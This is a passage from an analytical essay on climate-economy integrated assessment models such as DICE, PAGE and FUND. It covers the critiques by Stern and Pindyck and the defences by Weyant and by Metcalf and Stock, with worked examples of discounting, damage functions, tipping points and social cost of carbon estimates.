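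The growth assumption also reduces the weight of whatever damage remains, because the discount rate, R = δ + ηg, depends on growth. With η at 2, as in DICE-2007, a dollar lost by people 7.24 times richer counts for about 1/52 of a dollar lost today, before the modeller applies any pure time preference. If consumption instead fell by 1% a year, Nordhaus's own parameters would give:

R = 1.5% + 2 × (−1%) = −0.5%

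If climate damage left future generations poorer than people today, a dollar lost in the future would count for more than a dollar lost now. Stern concludes that market interest rates are a poor guide to discounting, because they reflect a world in which growth continues. Much of the dispute over discounting is therefore about how rich future generations will be.

### Half of output at 19°C

The third feature, weak damage, is easiest to see at temperatures that nobody expects. Ackerman and colleagues calculated how hot the world would have to become before DICE-2007 removed half of its output. Their answer was about 19°C, and the formula confirms it:

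share of output kept = 1 / (1 + 0.002838 × 19²) = 1 / 2.02 = 0.49

Stern thinks that humans might well be extinct at such a temperature, or at a much lower one. He cites research by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber on the combination of heat and humidity that kills people because the body can no longer cool itself. At 11 to 12°C of global warming, such conditions would occur where most people now live. In DICE-2007, 12°C of warming reduces output by 29%. With the DICE-2023 formula, the loss is 50%, which is still hard to reconcile with an almost uninhabitable planet.

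Nordhaus does not defend these figures. He told Stern that damage estimates at high temperatures were "placeholders subject to further research". He thought modellers needed them to run the model and should test how much they affected the results. Stern accepts the warning but says governments have to consider warming above 3°C, because scientific evidence indicates a real probability of it.

Estimated damage at high temperatures depends heavily on the power to which the modeller raises temperature. Ackerman and colleagues find that, if the coefficient stays the same, half of output in DICE is lost at about 7°C with the cube of temperature and at about 4.5°C with the fourth power, compared with 19°C with the square. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it also raises damage at low temperatures. At 2.5°C, the fourth power gives a loss of 10%, compared with Nordhaus's estimate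 of 1.77%. With a new coefficient chosen to match his estimate, half of output is lost at about 9.6°C with the cube and 6.9°C with the fourth power, still far below 19°C. Ackerman and colleagues know of no evidence that favors the square.

Stern admits that his own Review had the same fault. In its worst case, the world warmed by more than 8°C by 2200 and lost 35% of GDP, but the model assumed that the economy would be many times richer by then. The Review used PAGE, which deals with probability more fully than most IAMs do. But PAGE's probability distributions mostly spanned the results of existing models, so they could hardly include an outcome that none of those models had produced.

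This is an example of the fourth feature, narrow risk. Stern thinks a run could turn out as badly as scientists fear only if modellers used wide distributions for growth, temperature and damage together. He also doubts that output is the right thing to measure. China's recorded GDP fell by 4 to 5% a year between 1958 and 1962, while famine killed 20 to 30 million people or more. Some models put a money value on deaths and add it to lost output, but Stern would prefer to report deaths separately, because the conversion hides difficult ethical choices.

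### Four ways to make damage last

Stern proposes four changes to the models, all of which allow climate damage in one year to cause harm in later years. One is to count social, organizational and environmental capital as inputs to production. Businesses and governments depend on knowledge, networks and working relationships. Migration and conflict could destroy these, and the loss could last a long time.

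Another fix would be to account for damage to physical capital and land. Storms wreck buildings, and flooding may force people to abandon a coast and everything on it. In the model, the share of capital that survives from one year to the next would fall as temperature rises.

Capital can also survive but become less useful. A dam and its canals may be undamaged but produce little if their river changes course or dries up. Stern would represent this as a lasting reduction in productivity, so that output depends on past as well as current temperatures. Moyer and colleagues, whose work Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor cite, found that relaxing DICE's assumption of exogenous growth can raise the SCC by orders of magnitude.

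The last repair concerns learning. Many economists think that productivity grows because people learn from investing and producing. What farmers and fishers have learned in one climate may be less useful in another. People may also learn less from replacing what storms destroy than from investing in new things. If so, warming would slow productivity growth.

### Rebuilding DICE

Two years later, Stern and Simon Dietz, also an economist at the London School of Economics, built some of these repairs into the 2010 version of DICE. *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk* (Dietz and Stern 2015) presents two versions of the model. In the capital version, 30% of climate damage destroys capital. Because firms in this version learn by investing, the loss of capital also reduces the economy's stock of knowledge. In the productivity version, 5% of the damage reduces productivity, which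 also depends on investment but wears out much more slowly than machines and buildings.

They combined each version with three damage functions. One was Nordhaus's quadratic curve. Weitzman had proposed another, which adds a term in T^6.754 so that the world loses half its output at 6°C. Dietz and Stern added a third that reaches the same loss at 4°C. Their coefficients imply these losses:

| Warming | Quadratic | Half lost at 6°C | Half lost at 4°C |
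|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 3°C | 2.5% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 4°C | 4.3% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 6°C | 9% | 50% | 94% |

They kept Nordhaus's discounting, with δ at 1.5% and η at 1.5, which gives a rate of 4.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. Stern's ethical views about future generations therefore could not account for any change in the results.

Without new climate policy, the average person in standard DICE is more than 15 times richer in 2205 than in 2005. With quadratic damage, the figure is 13.3 times in the capital version and 11.4 times in the productivity version. With Weitzman's curve, the figures fall to 8.3 and 5.8 times. With the steepest curve, living standards in both versions peak before 2100 and end up around or below their 2005 level. Weitzman's curve produces a similar collapse if climate sensitivity is 6°C instead of 3°C.

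So lasting damage does not make the future poor without a steep damage function or very rapid warming. But it has a larger effect on the model's recommended carbon price for today. Dietz and Stern calculated this price with climate sensitivity drawn at random from a fat-tailed distribution based on the IPCC's 2013 report. The table shows their prices for 2015, converted to 2012 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. Standard DICE, with a fixed sensitivity of 3°C, gives about $14.

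| Damage function | Capital version | Productivity version |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $22 | $34 |
| Half lost at 6°C | $32 | $46 |
| Half lost at 4°C | $72 | $103 |

Dietz and Stern recommend a carbon price of $32 to $103 in 2015, rising to $82 to $260 within two decades. These ranges exclude their results with quadratic damage. They calculate that these prices would keep expected warming to about 1.5 to 2°C, compared with a peak of about 3.5°C under the best policy in standard DICE. Emissions would be cut by 25 to 48% in 2015, rather than the 16% in standard DICE. They warn against taking the higher figures too literally, because DICE includes no cost for changing an economy quickly.

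In his 2012 test, Pindyck assumed mild damage and found that fat tails mattered little. Dietz and Stern's results show the same pattern. In the capital version with quadratic damage, replacing the fixed climate sensitivity with random draws lowers the carbon price from about $24 to $22, but with the steepest damage curve it raises the price from about $56 to $72.

The experiment shows that DICE's result that emissions should be cut slowly depends on particular assumptions about growth and damage, and that changing them can justify faster cuts even without a low discount rate. It does not show that Dietz and Stern's assumptions are correct. Nobody has measured a 50% loss at 4°C, and they defend that figure as no less plausible than a 4% loss at temperatures that the world has probably not sustained for at least 10 million years. They also had little evidence for the share of damage that falls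 on productivity, for which Moyer and colleagues had tried values from 1 to 100%. Pindyck, who quotes a colleague's boast that he could make a model tie his shoelaces, could take all this as support for his view that modelers can get almost any result they want.

### Objections that better equations would not meet

Stern later became more doubtful that improving the models would be enough. With the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, he observed that several improved IAMs now produce recommendations close to the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C. But they consider this a mixed success, because small changes in the assumptions produce very different answers. They cite a survey in which estimates of the SCC ranged from −$13 to $2,387 a ton. A range that wide is of little use to policymakers, and averaging the estimates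 would mix good studies with bad ones.

Some of their objections concern the method itself. IAMs rank policies by expected utility, which is the welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Under extreme risk, the sum may not exist. With η at 2, the welfare from consumption C is −1/C, which falls without limit as C approaches zero. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that consumption drops to half its present level, a 1/4 chance that it drops to a quarter, a 1/8 chance that it drops to an eighth, and so on without end. Each outcome adds −1 to the total:

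(1/2 × −2) + (1/4 × −4) + (1/8 × −8) + … = −∞

If every available policy leaves some risk of this kind, they all receive the same score and the model cannot rank them. The example is artificial, and a modeller can avoid the problem by setting a minimum level of consumption, but the choice of minimum may then determine the result.

Another problem is what Stern and colleagues call deep uncertainty, where people cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The worst outcomes are the hardest to describe, so the list has gaps where they matter most. Preferences also change. If people come to prefer eating less meat, emissions fall with almost no loss of welfare, but a model with fixed preferences counts the change as a sacrifice.

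Stern and colleagues propose a guardrail instead. Governments would first rule out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then look for the best of the remaining ones. Drunk-driving laws similarly set a limit on blood alcohol instead of weighing the costs and benefits of each trip. People can use this approach without agreeing on a damage function or a discount rate, but they must agree that the risk beyond the limit is intolerable and that staying within it is affordable. Nordhaus disputes the second point, since he finds a limit of 1.5°C essentially infeasible in DICE. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that putting a temperature limit into an IAM can help find a good path to the target but cannot show what the target should be.

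They also think that IAMs overstate the cost of acting. Most of these models treat greenhouse gas emissions as the only market failure. In reality, inventors capture only part of the benefit of their research, households and poor countries struggle to borrow for investments that would pay off, and a new power grid needs planning that no single price can provide. Burning fossil fuels also causes much of the air pollution linked to about 15% of the world's deaths in 2018. Fixing these problems could make a climate target cheaper to meet and add benefits that the models omit. Stern and colleagues concede that, in theory, market failures can also lead to too much green investment, but they argue that the important ones lead to too little.

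Their argument about risk and discounting also depends on disputed assumptions about damage and growth. Cutting emissions pays off most if the climate turns out worse than expected. If people are poor in that case, the investment works like insurance, and society should accept a return below that of a safe asset. But Nordhaus once ran DICE 100 times with random inputs and found that the hotter worlds were usually the richer ones. As Ackerman and colleagues explain, faster growth in those runs caused more emissions, and the damage was too small to cancel the extra income. The insurance argument fails in such a model but works in one where warming can make the world poor.

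### Where Stern and Pindyck disagree

Stern and Pindyck agree that the damage function has little basis, that the models handle catastrophe badly and that governments should act anyway. Stern considered the US government's carbon value, by then about $35 a ton, "far better than zero", and Pindyck was willing to start with a tax at that level. They disagree about what economists know and can learn.

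Stern thinks the models underestimate damage, because most of what modellers leave out would make matters worse. This is a reasonable inference from his list, but the list consists mainly of dangers. Pindyck gives more weight to adaptation, which could make the damage smaller than expected. Nordhaus's revisions offer Stern only modest support so far, since the damage coefficient in DICE-2023 is about a fifth higher than in DICE-2007.

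Pindyck bases the case for a stringent policy on unlikely catastrophes, because he expects the most likely outcomes to add little to the social cost of carbon. Stern objects that describing the danger as a tail risk makes it sound remote. In 2013 he thought that 4°C of warming could be ruinous and that, on some projections, it was near the middle of the distribution. Emissions forecasts have since fallen, which weakens his point, but the DICE-2023 baseline still reaches 3.6°C in 2100.

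Stern and Pindyck differ most in what they expect from research. In 2013 Stern called for a new generation of models in climate science, impact studies and economics. He and his later co-authors no longer expect a better IAM to settle the matter, but they want many models, each built for a particular question, such as how to encourage innovation or reorganize a power system. In *The Growth Story of the 21st Century* (2025), Stern still sets out a research agenda for economists. Pindyck doubts that research will pin down the main climate feedbacks in the foreseeable future. He repeats his criticism of damage functions in a later book, quoted in a review by the Independent Institute.

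Stern and Pindyck therefore view delay differently. Stern considers waiting for better models dangerous, because carbon dioxide is very hard to remove from the air and countries that build coal plants today will want to keep using them. Pindyck agrees that emissions are in effect irreversible, but points out that money spent on cutting them is irreversible too. If the danger turns out to be small, nobody can recover the cost of a closed power plant. Pindyck finds it unclear whether these two effects together favor acting early or waiting, so his main reason for acting early is insurance.

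## The defence: an imperfect model is better than none

Economists who defend IAMs accept most of the faults that Pindyck and Stern list, but they don't think those faults make the models useless. Governments already have to set fuel standards for cars and decide whether to lease land for coal mining. Each decision puts some value on carbon emissions, and officials who leave emissions out are in effect valuing them at zero. The defenders think a rough calculation with known weaknesses is the best available way to estimate the value of emissions.

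### Where the uncertainty comes from

Weyant (2014), in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, argues that the uncertainty comes from the climate problem itself rather than from the models. For example, scientists did not know exactly how fast the deep ocean takes up heat, so the warming so far could be most of a small rise that is happening quickly, or the start of a much larger one that is happening slowly. Abandoning DICE would not settle the question, and the experts Pindyck wants to consult would also have to guess.

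In Weyant's view, a model is useful because it keeps track of how growth, emissions, temperature, damage and abatement affect one another. Nobody can solve the equations in their head, but with a model, a researcher can change one assumption and see what follows. Nordhaus (2017) writes in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* that linking the separate fields becomes more necessary as understanding of each advances.

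Some of these exercises can be done by hand. Nordhaus asked how much people today should pay to remove a newly discovered wrinkle in the climate system that would cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200, for ever. With Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and growth of 1.3%, the answer is about 80% of a year's consumption. With the DICE-2007 values of 5.5% and 2%, it is less than 0.01%. Nordhaus uses the example to argue against very low discount rates, though a critic could equally use the second figure to argue against high ones.

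Weyant credits the models with helping governments understand the advantages of carbon prices over direct regulation, the importance of getting many countries to take part, and the value of research into new technology. He says they also drew attention to how much the carbon price might swing under a cap on emissions. Most of these lessons concern the cost of cutting emissions, and governments could have learned them from a model without a damage function, so they defend IAMs in general better than they defend DICE, PAGE and FUND. Weyant complains that Pindyck writes as if only those three existed. Nordhaus, however, quotes a 1998 survey by Charles Kolstad, who thought that nearly all the results up to then had come from the small optimizing models.

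Pindyck also values the models for teaching, so he and Weyant disagree mainly about the models' numerical results. Weyant thinks the models are useful for starting to think about policy but shouldn't be used to settle it. For 2015, he puts the best carbon price in DICE at about $20 a ton, with a plausible range of $5 to $50. PAGE gives roughly four times as much as DICE, and FUND roughly a quarter. Pindyck takes a spread like this as evidence that the models can't guide policy, while Weyant thinks it reflects how much scientists and economists have yet to learn.

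In 2017 Weyant expected better science, modelling techniques and computers to give the models many more uses. Cai, who reviewed the field in 2025, still calls them crucial tools. He describes newer ways of handling uncertainty, including robust decision making, which looks for policies that work tolerably well under many different assumptions.

Weyant is right that the modellers did not create the ignorance. But a modeller can hide that ignorance by fitting one curve to an estimate at 2.5°C and extending it to 6°C, because the result looks equally reliable at both temperatures.

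### Why an agency needs a number

In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Metcalf and Stock (2017) start from the needs of American regulators. An agency that compares the costs and benefits of a rule has to give emissions a value, with some measure of its uncertainty. Metcalf and Stock argue that the true value, whatever it is, is clearly not zero. If an agency left carbon out while waiting for better science, it could justify a climate rule only by its side benefits, such as cleaner air. Before 2010, US agencies chose their own values, which ranged from zero to $68 a ton.

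A more subtle argument for a low value comes from monetary policy. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how well a policy works may do best to use it cautiously. Metcalf and Stock reply that this result depends on the model. Marc Giannoni, for example, found in 2002 that guarding against especially bad possibilities can require a stronger response. They add that even a good argument for acting cautiously is no reason to lower the estimate of the harm.

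Defenders of the models expect that decisions will have to be made before the uncertainty is resolved, so they think the social cost of carbon should be re-estimated as knowledge improves. The official US estimate for 2020 rose from $26 a ton in the 2010 calculation to $42 in the 2016 one, partly because modellers had updated their damage functions and added sea level rise. A revision that large is a good reason to keep updating the estimate, and also a sign of how provisional the first one was.

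Few people in this dispute would defend a value of zero, and both Stern and Pindyck preferred the official figure to none. Howard (2014), in *Omitted Damages*, a report for a project run by two environmental groups and a policy institute, considered $37 a ton a lower bound but urged agencies to use it. Rejecting zero is not a reason to prefer IAMs, since Pindyck's method also produces a number above zero. Metcalf and Stock must therefore also argue that the models produce a better number.

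### Five tests for a carbon value

Metcalf and Stock propose that a method for setting the SCC should meet five criteria:

1. It uses the best available science and measures the uncertainty.
2. Other people can inspect and repeat the calculation, and non-experts can broadly understand it.
3. Experts review the method, and the government updates it regularly.
4. It helps researchers see which questions most need work.
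5. Courts are unlikely to find it arbitrary, and politicians have as little influence over it as possible.

They then consider five alternatives to the US government's existing process, which averages the results of DICE, PAGE and FUND.

| Alternative | Attraction | Metcalf and Stock's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use no value until the science improves | Avoids a doubtful number | Indefensible, because it means a value of zero |
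| Let each agency calculate its own | Gives every rule some value | A step backwards: wasteful, hard to explain and less likely to use the best science |
| Average the carbon prices in places such as Sweden and California | Easy to explain and update | Fails most criteria, because those prices come from politics |
| Build an official government model | Could meet many of the criteria | The government may not keep the necessary staff, and the public may suspect political pressure |
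| Ask a panel of experts | Could use good science, show uncertainty and allow regular updates | Hard to repeat, open to politics and legally weak |

Existing carbon prices would match the SCC only if politicians had taken all the science into account and ignored the cost of cutting emissions. Metcalf and Stock consider this unrealistic, especially where the costs fall on powerful groups.

Metcalf and Stock think the existing process works reasonably well. For each discount rate, the government's working group ran three models under five scenarios, with 10,000 random draws of the climate sensitivity for each combination, and averaged the 150,000 results. But the group had no timetable for revisions and no formal outside review, and the president's executive office organized its work, which made the process look political. Metcalf and Stock support a proposal to update the estimate on a regular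 schedule, such as every five years, with reviews by the National Academy of Sciences. They also question whether three models with such different results deserve equal weight.

The five criteria are sensible, but Metcalf and Stock chose them with a working government process in mind. Requiring a repeatable calculation suits computer models. None of the criteria directly concerns whether a method can estimate the risk of catastrophe, which Pindyck considers the main question.

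### The expert panel

Metcalf and Stock picture the panel as a standing committee, appointed by the National Research Council, that would agree on a value and meet every five years to reconsider it. They object mainly that Pindyck appears to forbid the experts to use IAMs. Such a rule would exclude people who have spent much of their careers on the models, and Metcalf and Stock expect a court would find it arbitrary.

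Pindyck's 2015 proposal contains no such rule. He writes that some experts might base their opinions on IAMs and others on a climate model or their general knowledge, and he accepts all of these because he wants a range of views. The objection therefore does not apply to the proposal as he described it there.

Other objections are harder to answer. Governments usually choose panel members to represent a range of views, and Metcalf and Stock fear that this would let politics influence the process. Pindyck's own survey showed that the choice of experts matters. But he selected them by citations, a rule that outsiders can check and politicians would find hard to manipulate.

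Weyant also calls the early surveys of climate experts very useful but "quite crude", because they did not test whether the experts' probabilities were consistent or their opinions independent. People who trained with the same teachers or learned from the same models may share mistakes, so 500 replies can contain much less information than 500 independent judgments. Allowing experts to use IAMs answers Metcalf and Stock's objection but makes this problem worse, since the damage functions that Pindyck distrusts could influence the replies.

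Pindyck replies that IAMs also rest on expert opinion, but that the opinion is harder to see. He describes an IAM as a black box whose many equations are hard to judge individually and even harder to judge together. This is only partly fair. Nordhaus publishes DICE, the code for FUND is public, and Hope shares PAGE, which is proprietary, with researchers who ask permission. But Pindyck has a point, because anyone can look up the damage coefficient in DICE, while finding out why it has that value takes much longer.

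The table gives a judgment of the two methods on Metcalf and Stock's criteria, treating Pindyck's survey as the working example of his proposal.

| Criterion | The government's three models | A survey of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best science, with uncertainty | Good on emissions and gradual warming, poor on large damage | Shows disagreement well, but readers can't trace an answer back to evidence |
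| Open and repeatable | Repeatable, but hard for non-experts to follow | Easy to follow, but new respondents may give a different result |
| Review and updates | Possible, though there was no fixed schedule | Possible, at the cost of a new survey |
| Guidance for research | Good, because researchers can vary one input at a time | Limited, because the answers seldom explain why experts disagree |
| Courts and politics | A federal court had supported its use by 2014 | Untested |

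The models do better overall, mainly because researchers can examine their individual parts. There is little evidence for either method to use in estimating the size and probability of very large losses.

### Nordhaus and the 3°C limit

Nordhaus claims less for his model than critics sometimes imply. According to Weyant, Nordhaus agrees with many of Pindyck's individual criticisms but not with the conclusion that the models have little or no value. In his 2011 survey, Nordhaus calls knowledge of climate damage "very meager" and says the estimates cannot reliably include tipping points, species extinction or ocean acidification.

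In the private message about "placeholders" that Stern published, Nordhaus also said he did not think there was enough evidence to extrapolate reliably above 3°C. He proposed judging figures beyond that point by how much they changed results such as the current SCC.

If today's carbon price hardly depends on what happens at 5°C, not knowing the damage at 5°C is less of a problem. Nordhaus published a calculation in 2014 that helps to test this, and Weyant reports the results. Nordhaus assumed a catastrophic damage function with a threshold, T*:

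share of output lost = 0.01 × (T / T*)^8

At the threshold, the world loses 1% of its output. At one and a half times the threshold, it loses 26%, and before warming reaches twice the threshold, nothing is left. With a threshold of 2°C, for example, 3°C of warming destroys about a quarter of output. The table shows the SCC for 2015, in 2005 dollars:

| Threshold | Best policy from the start | No abatement for a century |
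|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | $125 | $1,495 |
| 2°C | $54 | $1,046 |
| 3°C | $24 | $197 |
| 4°C | $19 | $33 |

The ordinary version of DICE gave a social cost of carbon (SCC) of about $18 under the best policy. If governments act at once, a steep rise in damage above 4°C barely changes the SCC, while a steep rise above 3°C increases it by a third. Weyant concludes that catastrophic damage generally makes the SCC extreme only when governments fail to adopt good policies.

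This gives some support for using placeholders, but that support depends on the first column. DICE finds the best policy with perfect foresight, so the planner knows where the threshold is and can avoid going far beyond it. Real governments don't know where it is, and they have cut emissions by much less than DICE recommended. According to Weyant, US rules have also generally required agencies to calculate the SCC on a path without new climate policy. The second column is closer to that calculation, and in that column moving the threshold from 4°C to 3°C multiplies the SCC by six.

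### What the older models contained

An early reply to Pindyck's charge that the models ignore catastrophe appeared in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The article calls the charge "not strictly correct", but concedes that the models typically give catastrophe only token treatment. According to the article, this does no harm as long as officials know about the gap and can allow for extra risk themselves.

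DICE and PAGE may give catastrophe more than token weight. Weyant reports that the possibility of catastrophe accounted for roughly 70% of all damage at 2.5°C of warming in both models. FUND had no separate allowance for it.

DICE's allowance for catastrophe goes back to a survey of experts that Nordhaus published in 1994. For the 1999 version of the model, which they described in a book in 2000, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer turned the risk of catastrophe into a willingness to pay to avoid it. According to Howard, they estimated catastrophic losses alongside losses to farming, coasts, health and other categories at 2.5°C and 6°C of warming, and fitted the damage function to the totals. DICE-2007 kept the same categories.

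In DICE-2007, 2.5°C of warming reduced output by a total of 1.77%. If 70% of that loss was for catastrophe, the catastrophe allowance was about 1.2% of output and all other harm only about 0.5%. As a rough comparison, a 4% chance of losing 30% of output has an expected loss of 1.2%. The US government used this version in 2010, so the largest part of the damage in one of its three models still came from expert opinion collected in the early 1990s. Pindyck's proposal also relies on expert opinion, which makes it less of a break with DICE than either side suggests. He would ask many more people, ask them again, and show the answers separately instead of mixing them into a curve.

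Nordhaus changed the method for DICE-2013. He fitted a curve to 13 published estimates of damage and then raised it by 25% to cover what they left out. Howard lists these omissions as lost biodiversity, ocean acidification, political reactions, rising seas, changes in ocean circulation, catastrophic events and uncertainty about almost everything else. An addition of 25% makes up one fifth of the new total, so all these harms together received a much smaller share than catastrophe alone had before. Some of the 13 estimates may also include catastrophe, but Howard found it nearly impossible to work out what the combined curve contains. He advised the government to be wary of using this version.

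PAGE treats catastrophe as an event that may or may not happen. Hope's model has 31 uncertain inputs, and some runs cross a threshold that adds a sudden loss to the gradual damage. For the 2009 version, Hope gave each damage parameter a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and the computer draws at random from that range. In 100,000 runs, the average SCC under the best policy was $71 a ton and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, was $266. Without the highest 1% of results, or about 1,000 runs, the standard deviation fell to $56. Howard also cites Hope's finding that damage from tipping points can matter as much to the SCC as ordinary economic damage.

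PAGE comes closest to what the critics ask for, but Pindyck's objection to Monte Carlo simulation still applies, because Hope had to choose the ranges. The rest of PAGE is also less independent than it looks, since Howard finds that Hope based its ordinary damage largely on earlier versions of DICE and FUND, though with a wider range in case their estimates were too low.

These differences affect the results. The working group's 2013 calculation used the same scenarios and climate sensitivities for all three models. It gave these values for a ton emitted in 2015, in 2005 dollars:

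| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2010 | $11 | $31 | $48 |
| PAGE | $20 | $59 | $85 |
| FUND | $3 | $17 | $30 |

Pindyck argues that the choice of model matters little compared with the discount rate. In this table, halving the rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the SCC in DICE just over fourfold, while moving from FUND to PAGE at 3% more than triples it. His claim holds over a wider range of rates, but within the range the government considered, the model mattered almost as much. Catastrophe is one reason for the gap between FUND and PAGE. Another is that FUND assumes people adapt well, for instance by changing crops or irrigating. Because the government gave the models equal weight, a third of its runs came from a model without a separate allowance for catastrophe.

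To allow for extreme outcomes, the government also published a higher estimate, the 95th percentile of its runs at a 3% discount rate, which was about three times the central value. But it used the same damage functions, so it could include extreme warming but no damage more severe than the modellers had assumed.

Howard finds that all three models made no allowance for unknown catastrophes and almost none for war, violence or mass migration, although FUND included some migration caused by rising seas. Weyant points out that the models' simplified climate equations match full-scale climate models when conditions change gradually, but not when they change abruptly. A modeller can add a cost for an abrupt change, but the climate equations are poor at simulating one.

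DICE and PAGE gave catastrophe most of the weight at moderate warming, so it is wrong to say they ignored it. However, that weight came from the modellers' own judgment.

### Likely harm in poor countries

Metcalf and Stock object to counting only catastrophe, though they have no strong view on whether economists should calculate its cost inside an IAM or separately. Over the next few decades, they expect climate change to disrupt the lives of particularly vulnerable people, many of them in developing countries, whether or not a catastrophe happens. They add that leaving this harm out of the carbon value would weaken American credibility in climate negotiations.

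The warning applies to Pindyck's survey, in which he calculated the benefit of avoiding losses above 20% of world GDP, and casts doubt on his view that the most likely outcomes matter little. The ordinary damage in DICE-2007 looks minor, at about 0.5% of world output for 2.5°C of warming, but Nordhaus expects the heaviest losses in poor and tropical regions, such as India and tropical Africa, where the same sum is a much larger part of people's income.

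DICE does not handle this well either, because it treats the world as a single region and adds up losses without regard to who bears them. Weyant points out that about two billion people live in places without working markets. They have almost no measured income to lose, so severe harm to them may barely reduce measured output. Some models try to value harm outside markets, but he considers the methods crude. Economists also disagree about how to convert losses in poor countries into dollars, and the choice of exchange rate alone can change the value of damage in China, relative to rich countries, by a factor of two or more.

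## What the damage functions rest on

Nordhaus, Stern and Pindyck all think the evidence for the damage function is poor at high temperatures. They disagree about how good it is at lower temperatures, and judging that requires looking at where the numbers come from.

In 2014 the IPCC collected 19 published estimates of how warming would change world income. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) reports that they ranged from a gain of 2.3% at 1°C of warming to a loss of 12.4% at 3.2°C. The estimate for the most warming, 5.4°C, was a loss of 6.1%, about half the loss estimated at 3.2°C. Nordhaus fitted a later DICE curve to a selection of these few, conflicting estimates, hardly any of which are for warming above 4°C.

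### Adding up sectors

The oldest method is to estimate the loss in each sector of the economy and add up the results. Nordhaus did this for the United States in 1991 and estimated that 3°C of warming would cost about a quarter of 1% of national income in the sectors he could quantify. He thought the total might be 1% with an allowance for everything else, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and his hunch was that the loss would be no more than 2%. By Keen and colleagues' count, 11 of the 18 studies behind the IPCC's collection used the same method.

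Estimating damages sector by sector and adding them up lets other people check the parts. If the figure for wheat is wrong, an agronomist can explain why. But the total includes only the harms somebody thought to list, and it tends to miss harm that spreads from one sector to another.

Keen and colleagues object most to the assumption that warming does not affect sectors sheltered from the weather, which produce most of a rich country's output. An air-conditioned factory or office can still lose workers, electricity, suppliers or customers because of the heat outside. The assumption is easier to defend for the United States in 1991, where Nordhaus started, than for a world in which billions of people work without cooling.

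Research on heat and labor suggests that the omission matters. *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity* (Kerlin 2026) reports a University of California, Davis, estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 cost $41 in lost productivity from heat stress alone. The DICE-2023 estimate for all harm from a ton emitted in 2020 is $50 to $66. The comparison is rough because the two calculations may use different discount rates, but it would be surprising if lost productivity from heat stress accounted for most of the total harm.

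### Comparing hot places with cold ones

Other researchers compare places with different climates. If regions with an average temperature of 25°C produce less than otherwise similar regions at 22°C, they treat the gap as an estimate of the output lost to 3°C of warming. This method allows for adaptation, because people in hot places have had centuries to adjust their crops, buildings and working hours.

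However, hot and cold places also differ in their history, diseases and governments, and researchers have to assume that they have statistically separated these differences from the effect of temperature. The comparison also leaves out the cost of adjusting from one climate to another, and changes that would happen everywhere at once, such as a rise in sea level.

At high temperatures, the method has no places left to compare. Keen and colleagues cite research projecting that 3.8°C of global warming would make Jakarta's heat and humidity deadly all year round. Other measures of dangerous heat put such conditions at much higher levels of warming. But if the research is even roughly right, no city today has that climate, so economists have no data on what such a city would produce.

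### Asking experts

Nordhaus surveyed experts in 1994, and Pindyck did so in 2016. In February 2026, the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, published a report with a newer survey. According to Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, the researchers consulted 68 climate scientists, who strongly agreed that current damage functions understate the risks. Many of their objections concern the use of average global temperature, which hides the extremes that do the harm. For example, a winter storm in Texas in 2021 caused more than $195 billion of damage but barely affected the global average.

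The report combines several possible curves, adjusted to fit the experts' views, and recommends that central banks consider losses of 44 to 88% of GDP at 3°C. Even the lower figure is 14 times the loss in DICE-2023.

This is good evidence that climate scientists distrust the economists' curves, but much weaker evidence for a loss of 44%. Climate scientists know more than economists about how ice sheets or rainfall patterns might fail, but a share of GDP is an economic quantity. In Pindyck's survey, climate scientists' answers also implied an SCC almost twice as high as economists' answers did. The report acknowledges that every candidate curve fits the records of past disasters so badly that the records cannot show which is right. The range therefore depends on the experts' judgment and on how the researchers turned it into equations.

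### The dispute over tipping points

The most specific charge against Nordhaus concerns his use of a 2008 survey of tipping points by Timothy Lenton and other climate scientists. They identified nine large parts of the climate system that could tip this century. Arctic summer sea ice might tip at 0.5 to 2°C of warming and the Greenland ice sheet at 1 to 2°C. They warned that at least five others "could surprise us". In the 2013 manual for DICE, Nordhaus cited the survey as consistent with a smooth damage curve without thresholds. In *The Climate Casino* he wrote that Lenton's group had found no critical tipping element with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C.

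Lenton is one of Keen's co-authors, so he is well placed to explain what the survey meant. The 300 years for Greenland was the time the ice would take to melt once it passed the threshold, but Nordhaus wrote as if it were the time before anything critical could happen. The survey had excluded any system whose fate would be decided after 2100. Keen and colleagues think Nordhaus may have relied on another table of Lenton's, which gave the loss of Arctic sea ice a low impact score. But Lenton had scored the tipping points only against one another, and noted that most would rank high compared with other effects of climate change.

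Keen and colleagues are right about the survey. Nordhaus can partly defend the economics, because harm that an ice sheet causes over several centuries has a small present value at DICE's discount rates. That could justify a low figure for Greenland, but not the claim that the thresholds are far away.

Older versions of DICE included a large allowance for catastrophe, so the further charge that economists neglected tipping points is too broad. As Keen and colleagues themselves describe, Nordhaus allowed for a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north. He assumed that a collapse would cost 25% of world GDP, and later 30%, and he put its probability at 0.6% with 3°C of warming and 3.4% with 6°C. He also assumed that people strongly dislike risk, so they would give up 1% of GDP to avoid the danger at 3°C and 7% at 6°C. This item made up about half of the total damage at 3°C,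 and Keen and colleagues argue that a more realistic probability would make it much larger.

The closest thing to a reply is the higher damage curve in DICE-2023, which includes an allowance for tipping points. Keen and colleagues had found that nearly every revision of DICE between 1992 and 2018 lowered the curve.

### What hot years can show

Since the 2010s, many new estimates have come from statistics on past weather. A typical study follows many countries over several decades and tests whether each grows more slowly in its hotter years. In an influential 2015 paper, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used an equation of this kind, here without its terms for rainfall:

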